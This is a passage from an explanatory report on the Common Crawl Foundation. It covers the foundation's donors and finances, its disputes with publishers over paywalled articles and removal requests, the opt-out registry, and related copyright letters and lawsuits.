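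The donors behind three of the entries are hard to identify. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants, so someone other than Stanford probably chose to give the $100,000. The "Schmidt Foundation" may be one of the charities linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, but the return does not make this clear. "Computer Communications" has a Washington address and is probably the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies.

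The small amounts missing from the list are probably gifts from the Maria Foundation. Grantable records one of $10,000 in each year, which almost exactly matches the missing amount. Common Crawl should have named this donor, because the form requires the names of all who gave $5,000 or more. Grantable also lists a Stanford gift in 2024, which is probably the same $100,000 recorded in a different financial year.

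The foundation also left Anthropic, a large new donor, out of one answer on the form. It answered "no" when asked whether anyone had become a "substantial contributor" during the year, which means a donor who has given more than $5,000 and more than 2% of everything the foundation has ever received. By the end of 2023 the foundation had received about $5.5 million, so the threshold was about $110,000, and Anthropic had given more than twice that. The answer matters because substantial contributors count as insiders. The foundation did name Anthropic and the amount elsewhere in the same return.

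#### How secure the new income is

The foundation no longer depends on one person's annual gift, but most of the new money is not yet regular income. Of the eight donors listed in 2023, only Elbaz, Anthropic, OpenAI and Civic Ventures gave again in 2024. The "Schmidt Foundation" gift replaced most of the $275,000 that the other four had given.

Its costs are also harder to cut now that it has salaries to pay. It ended 2024 with $1,467,835 in cash, more than twice as much as two years earlier. That would last about 13 months at 2024's rate of spending, down from nearly four years at the end of 2022.

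If either Elbaz or the two AI companies had stopped giving, Common Crawl would have had an annual shortfall of about $359,000 at 2024's level of income and spending. Its cash would have lasted about four years, or about 20 months if all three had stopped.

The 2024 return is the latest available on Siviq and Grantable. The foundation signed its 2023 and 2024 returns in the November after each year ended, so it may have filed the 2025 return only in the past few weeks. Until a copy appears, it is unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI gave for a third year, or how many of the newer engineers are employees.

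## Who decides and who answers: publishers, AI donors and the foundation's critics

As Common Crawl took on new staff and donors, outsiders began to dispute what the archive should contain, whether publishers could get their work removed from it and what AI companies could do with it. Skrenta has usually answered for the foundation, and sometimes a lawyer has. Elbaz chairs the board, but his known statements on these subjects come mostly from older interviews.

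### The Mozilla report and the decision not to curate

Mozilla (2024) published Baack's report on 6 February 2024. Baack wanted to know how the values of the people at Common Crawl affected the AI models trained on its data. He interviewed Skrenta and Nagel for about 40 minutes each, then compared their answers with the foundation's website, its mailing list, three published interviews with Elbaz and two with former directors. Common Crawl commented on a draft. Baack did not interview Elbaz, so his report is better evidence of how the staff explained the foundation's policies than of how the board made them.

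Baack found that the foundation's priorities were a poor fit for AI training. Common Crawl leaves its pages largely unfiltered, whereas AI developers need text without hate speech, pornography and junk. Skrenta thought developers should do the filtering themselves, "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". Baack thought both shared the responsibility. Developers often relied on crude filters, but Common Crawl was also promoting its role in AI. Its home page had not mentioned language models until August 2023, when a redesign featured them prominently.

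Baack expected Skrenta to keep the policy he had inherited, but suggested several changes that would not require the foundation to filter the archive.

| Baack's recommendation | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Explain the archive's biases and label pages by language, quality and toxicity | Common Crawl published IBM's quality and subject labels in 2025 |
| Let communities help choose pages | Volunteers suggest pages in under-represented languages |
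| Require AI developers to credit Common Crawl | No sign of such a rule |
| Require developers to document how they prevent harmful or infringing output | No sign of such a rule |
| Create a formal way to make requests about the crawl | A public registry, but only for requests to be left out |
| Be more open about governance and finances | More frequent updates, but little about the board or the budget |

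Most of the progress has been on changes that staff already wanted or users had asked for. Common Crawl told the British government that about 43% of its content was in English, and that it had started its Web Languages project because of demand for other languages. There seems to have been no progress on the two recommendations that would have placed new duties on AI developers.

### Paywalled articles

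The most serious accusations came in November 2025, when the journalist Alex Reisner wrote in The Atlantic that Common Crawl was supplying AI companies with articles that publishers had reserved for subscribers (*The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, 2025). Skrenta replied on 4 November in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), where he refers to the article by another headline, "The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work".

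Reisner's explanation is that many news sites send the whole article to the reader's browser, along with code that hides the text from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, according to the summary in PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl the AI training data backdoor* (2026), so the full article goes into the archive.

Skrenta replied that the crawler does not log in to websites, go "behind paywalls" or use any method designed to evade restrictions. All of this can be true, because the method Reisner described requires none of it. But Skrenta also wrote, "We do not scrape paywalled material." That is true only if "paywalled" excludes articles whose text the website sends to everyone, and most readers would not understand the word that way.

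The evidence shows how subscriber articles can enter the archive, but not whether copying them is lawful. It also gives no reason to think anyone at Common Crawl set out to collect them, since a crawler that saves pages without running their code collects them automatically. *A Profile of Common Crawl*, a commentary on Reisner's article, points out that publishers send the full text partly to help search engines and could build harder paywalls. It still treats their objections as understandable, because AI has made a once reasonable compromise much worse for them.

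### Requests to remove articles

Reisner's second accusation was that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers about removing their work. The New York Times asked it to remove articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, acting for Danish publishers, began making requests a year later. PPC Land reports that in December 2024 the foundation's lawyer told the Danish group that "approximately 50%" of its content was gone. Reisner found that articles from the Times and the Danish publishers were still available in November 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

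Skrenta denied that anyone had lied. He said the foundation responded promptly to each request but could not edit published WARC files without breaking their integrity. It therefore left the affected addresses out of later crawls and made them inaccessible through its search tools. He added that nobody at the foundation had ever called the work instantaneous or complete.

#### Why deletion is hard

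A WARC file is a long series of records, one for each downloaded page. Common Crawl publishes an index that lists each page's file and its record's starting position and length. Cutting a record out of the middle of a file shifts every later record, so the index entries for those records point to the wrong places.

To delete a page, the foundation would have to upload a new version of the whole file containing it, because Amazon's storage service does not let users change part of a stored file. A large newspaper's pages are spread across many files in each of dozens of crawls, and the foundation would also have to remove their extracted text from the WET files. Researchers also need old crawls to stay the same to repeat earlier studies. Deletion would not affect copies that AI companies had already downloaded.

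This makes deletion slow and expensive, but not impossible. The foundation could replace a page with filler of the same length, which would keep the index correct. Its lawyer also implied to the Danish group that it could remove old material. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, mentions the removal of more than two million Dutch articles in November 2025 after action by BREIN, an anti-piracy group. If that is right, the foundation was able to delete on a large scale in the same month that Skrenta said it could not edit the files.

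#### What the evidence settles

Articles remained in the archive after publishers had asked for their removal. Skrenta effectively conceded this when he described hiding pages and skipping them in future, but not deleting the stored copies. A publisher who searched for its own site could see "no captures" while its articles were still in the files. Skrenta said the message reflected how the foundation builds its indices and was not meant as legal confirmation of removal. But by his own account, the foundation hid pages from its search tools as part of its response to publishers, so it should have expected some of them to conclude that their articles had been deleted.

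It is harder to say whether anyone lied. According to PPC Land, Reisner found files that had not changed since 2016. That is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's 50% figure unless the deletions were in other files or the lawyer was counting hidden pages. The full correspondence, which would show what each publisher was told, is not public.

### AI donors and influence

Reisner also pointed to donations from AI companies. Skrenta denied that the foundation had become closer to the industry. He wrote that recent donations to it, including those from AI companies, were "a small fraction of our overall operating needs" and that no donor had any control over what it collected, published or removed.

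The foundation's tax returns contradict the first of these statements. Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI together equaled 83% of its expenses in 2023 and 38% in 2024. The statement might be true if Skrenta was counting the value of the storage Amazon provides, but he did not say he was. He was right that the foundation discloses its donors.

Critics have also slightly overstated AI donors' share of the funding. In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers, said that more than 60% of the 2024 donations came from donors closely tied to AI companies or data brokers, and more than half from Anthropic, OpenAI and the "Schmidt Foundation". Those three did give 51%, but the 60% figure depends on a broad definition of close ties. Adding Microsoft, Hugging Face and Skye Global AI brings the share to only 56%.

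#### What the donations could have bought

Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to pay for access, because anyone can download the archive for free. The policies that help them most, free commercial use and very little filtering, are older than their donations. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the archive three years before the company's first recorded gift. So the donations cannot explain why Common Crawl adopted these policies.

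The two companies' gifts could make the policies harder to change. If Common Crawl banned AI training, as the News/Media Alliance wants, it would risk losing them. Skrenta could see that without instructions from a donor. But a ban would also go against principles the foundation held long before the gifts, so its reluctance doesn't prove that the donors influenced it. Grant agreements, messages between donors and staff, or records of board discussions would be much better evidence, but none of these seem to be public.

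#### Safeguards

Neither AI company has a seat on the board, so the board has some independence from AI donors. It has no independence from the foundation's founder, who is still the largest donor.

Skrenta cited no rule or policy to support his assurance that donors have no control. Common Crawl does not appear to publish board minutes, a conflict-of-interest policy or conditions for accepting gifts, though it may have such policies. Most large American charities must state on their tax returns whether they have a conflict-of-interest policy, but the form for private foundations does not include that question.

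US law bans most private dealings between a foundation and its large donors, but exempts some services that the foundation offers the public on the same terms. Free downloads by Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore be unlikely to break the rule, though a private arrangement to give a donor special access might.

### Elbaz and Skrenta on copyright

Elbaz said in a 2012 interview that fair use allowed people to do certain things with the world's data, and that there was no problem as long as they stayed within fair use and respected copyright. Skrenta took a broader position when he told Reisner, "The robots are people too." He also said that publishers who did not want their content on the internet should not have put it there.

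Elbaz described what users owed to copyright owners, whereas Skrenta claimed a right for machines to read. Skrenta's view was not a sudden reaction to criticism, since he had told Baack in 2023 that he would challenge any rule that let a human read a web page but not a machine. He had also objected to "ripping pages out of the internet" to change how a language model behaves.

The policy has changed less than the foundation's argument for it. Under Elbaz's early leadership, the foundation gave the data to businesses as well as researchers and left them responsible for using it lawfully. Its 2011 terms of use prohibited users from breaking the law, including by violating intellectual property rights. The current terms are more explicit about AI and require users to cover Common Crawl's losses if their AI training or their models' output leads to a copyright claim.

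The News/Media Alliance sees this clause as an invitation to train AI on the archive and a tacit admission that doing so without permission is unlawful. The clause is weak evidence of an admission, because organisations often ask for indemnities against claims they expect to defeat. It does show that the foundation anticipated AI training, chose not to forbid it and tried to pass the legal risk to users. It is unclear who approved the wording or when.

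Skrenta also told Reisner that The Atlantic was not a crucial part of the internet, according to *A Profile of Common Crawl*. If so, losing the magazine's articles would do the archive little harm. His resistance to removal makes more sense as principle, or as concern about what would happen if thousands of publishers asked for the same.

### The opt-out registry and the publishers' letters

Seven weeks before Reisner's article, on 17 September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) launched its Opt-Out Registry, a public list of every legal request it had received from publishers to be left out. The announcement was in the foundation's name, with no individual author. The foundation explained that many users did not know about the requests and that the registry would alert them. It promised to honour "legitimate" requests and keep the list up to date, but did not promise to delete anything from old crawls.

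The registry gives publishers less control than its name suggests. Robots.txt is still the main technical way to keep the crawler out, and it works only for future crawls. But the registry has a legal use, because an AI company will find it harder to claim that it did not know a publisher objected. Some of the foundation's donors may not welcome this.

On 29 April 2026 the News/Media Alliance wrote to Skrenta that some of its members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier, without result. It noted that Common Crawl's terms allow it to remove any content at any time. It also complained that the registry was one of 27 items at the bottom of the home page and included no instruction to leave the listed material alone.

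The alliance asked Common Crawl to delete articles on request, ban AI use in its terms and cut off users who broke the ban. It wanted the registry to carry a warning and, if publishers requested it, contact details for buying a licence. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the alliance's president, Danielle Coffey, urged the foundation to "act like the good actor they claim to be".

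The letter also asked Common Crawl to add more names to the registry. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) listed CNN, NBC and USA Today among 20 publishers opting out. Tobitt reported that by 9 June the registry listed more than 900 news websites under the alliance's entry. Common Crawl therefore met this request within six weeks, but there is no sign that it has agreed to ban AI use.

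#### A second letter

In June the lawyer for another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. The group's members include the Associated Press, the New York Times, Bloomberg and NPR, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*. The group demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting and sharing members' protected content and remove what it already had. It also rejected the idea behind the registry, arguing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime" and that publishers should not have to ask to be left out.

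The new element in the letter was a possible claim of misrepresentation. Digital Content Next said Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying with a removal request, but said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. The group's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraud or negligence. That claim would depend on what Skrenta, his staff and the foundation's lawyers had told publishers, and whether publishers had relied on it, so it could succeed even if a court found the copying to be fair use. Tobitt reported that Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

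Common Crawl kept crawling. Common Crawl released an October 2026 crawl of 2.16 billion pages.

### New rules and lawsuits

Skrenta's team has also tried to influence the rules that will govern crawling. In March 2025, Common Crawl's *Submission to the UK’s Copyright and AI Consultation* (2025) supported a legal exception for text and data mining, which would let people copy works for computer analysis without asking each owner for permission. The foundation said the law should also respect creators' rights.

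Common Crawl has taken part in the AIPREF working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. The group is designing a standard way for websites to state whether AI developers may use their content. Common Crawl's *October/November 2025 Newsletter* (2025) covered the task force's meeting in Montréal, and in June 2026 Skrenta said the foundation was still contributing. This fits his view that developers should make decisions about content when they use it. But stating a preference does not remove old articles from the archive, and it matters only if developers follow it or the law makes them.

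Copyright owners have mostly sued the companies that used the data. The New York Times cited Common Crawl in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2026 the music publisher Reservoir sued Anthropic, but not the foundation, over 853 songs. Reservoir alleges that Anthropic trained its Claude models on lyrics obtained through Common Crawl and other datasets, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026).

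Both trade bodies sent letters, but there is no sign that either had sued Common Crawl by early December 2026. The foundation has small cash reserves, so it would be a poor target for anyone seeking large damages. A publisher might still sue to force it to delete articles, and such a case could also require it to hand over its correspondence about removal requests.
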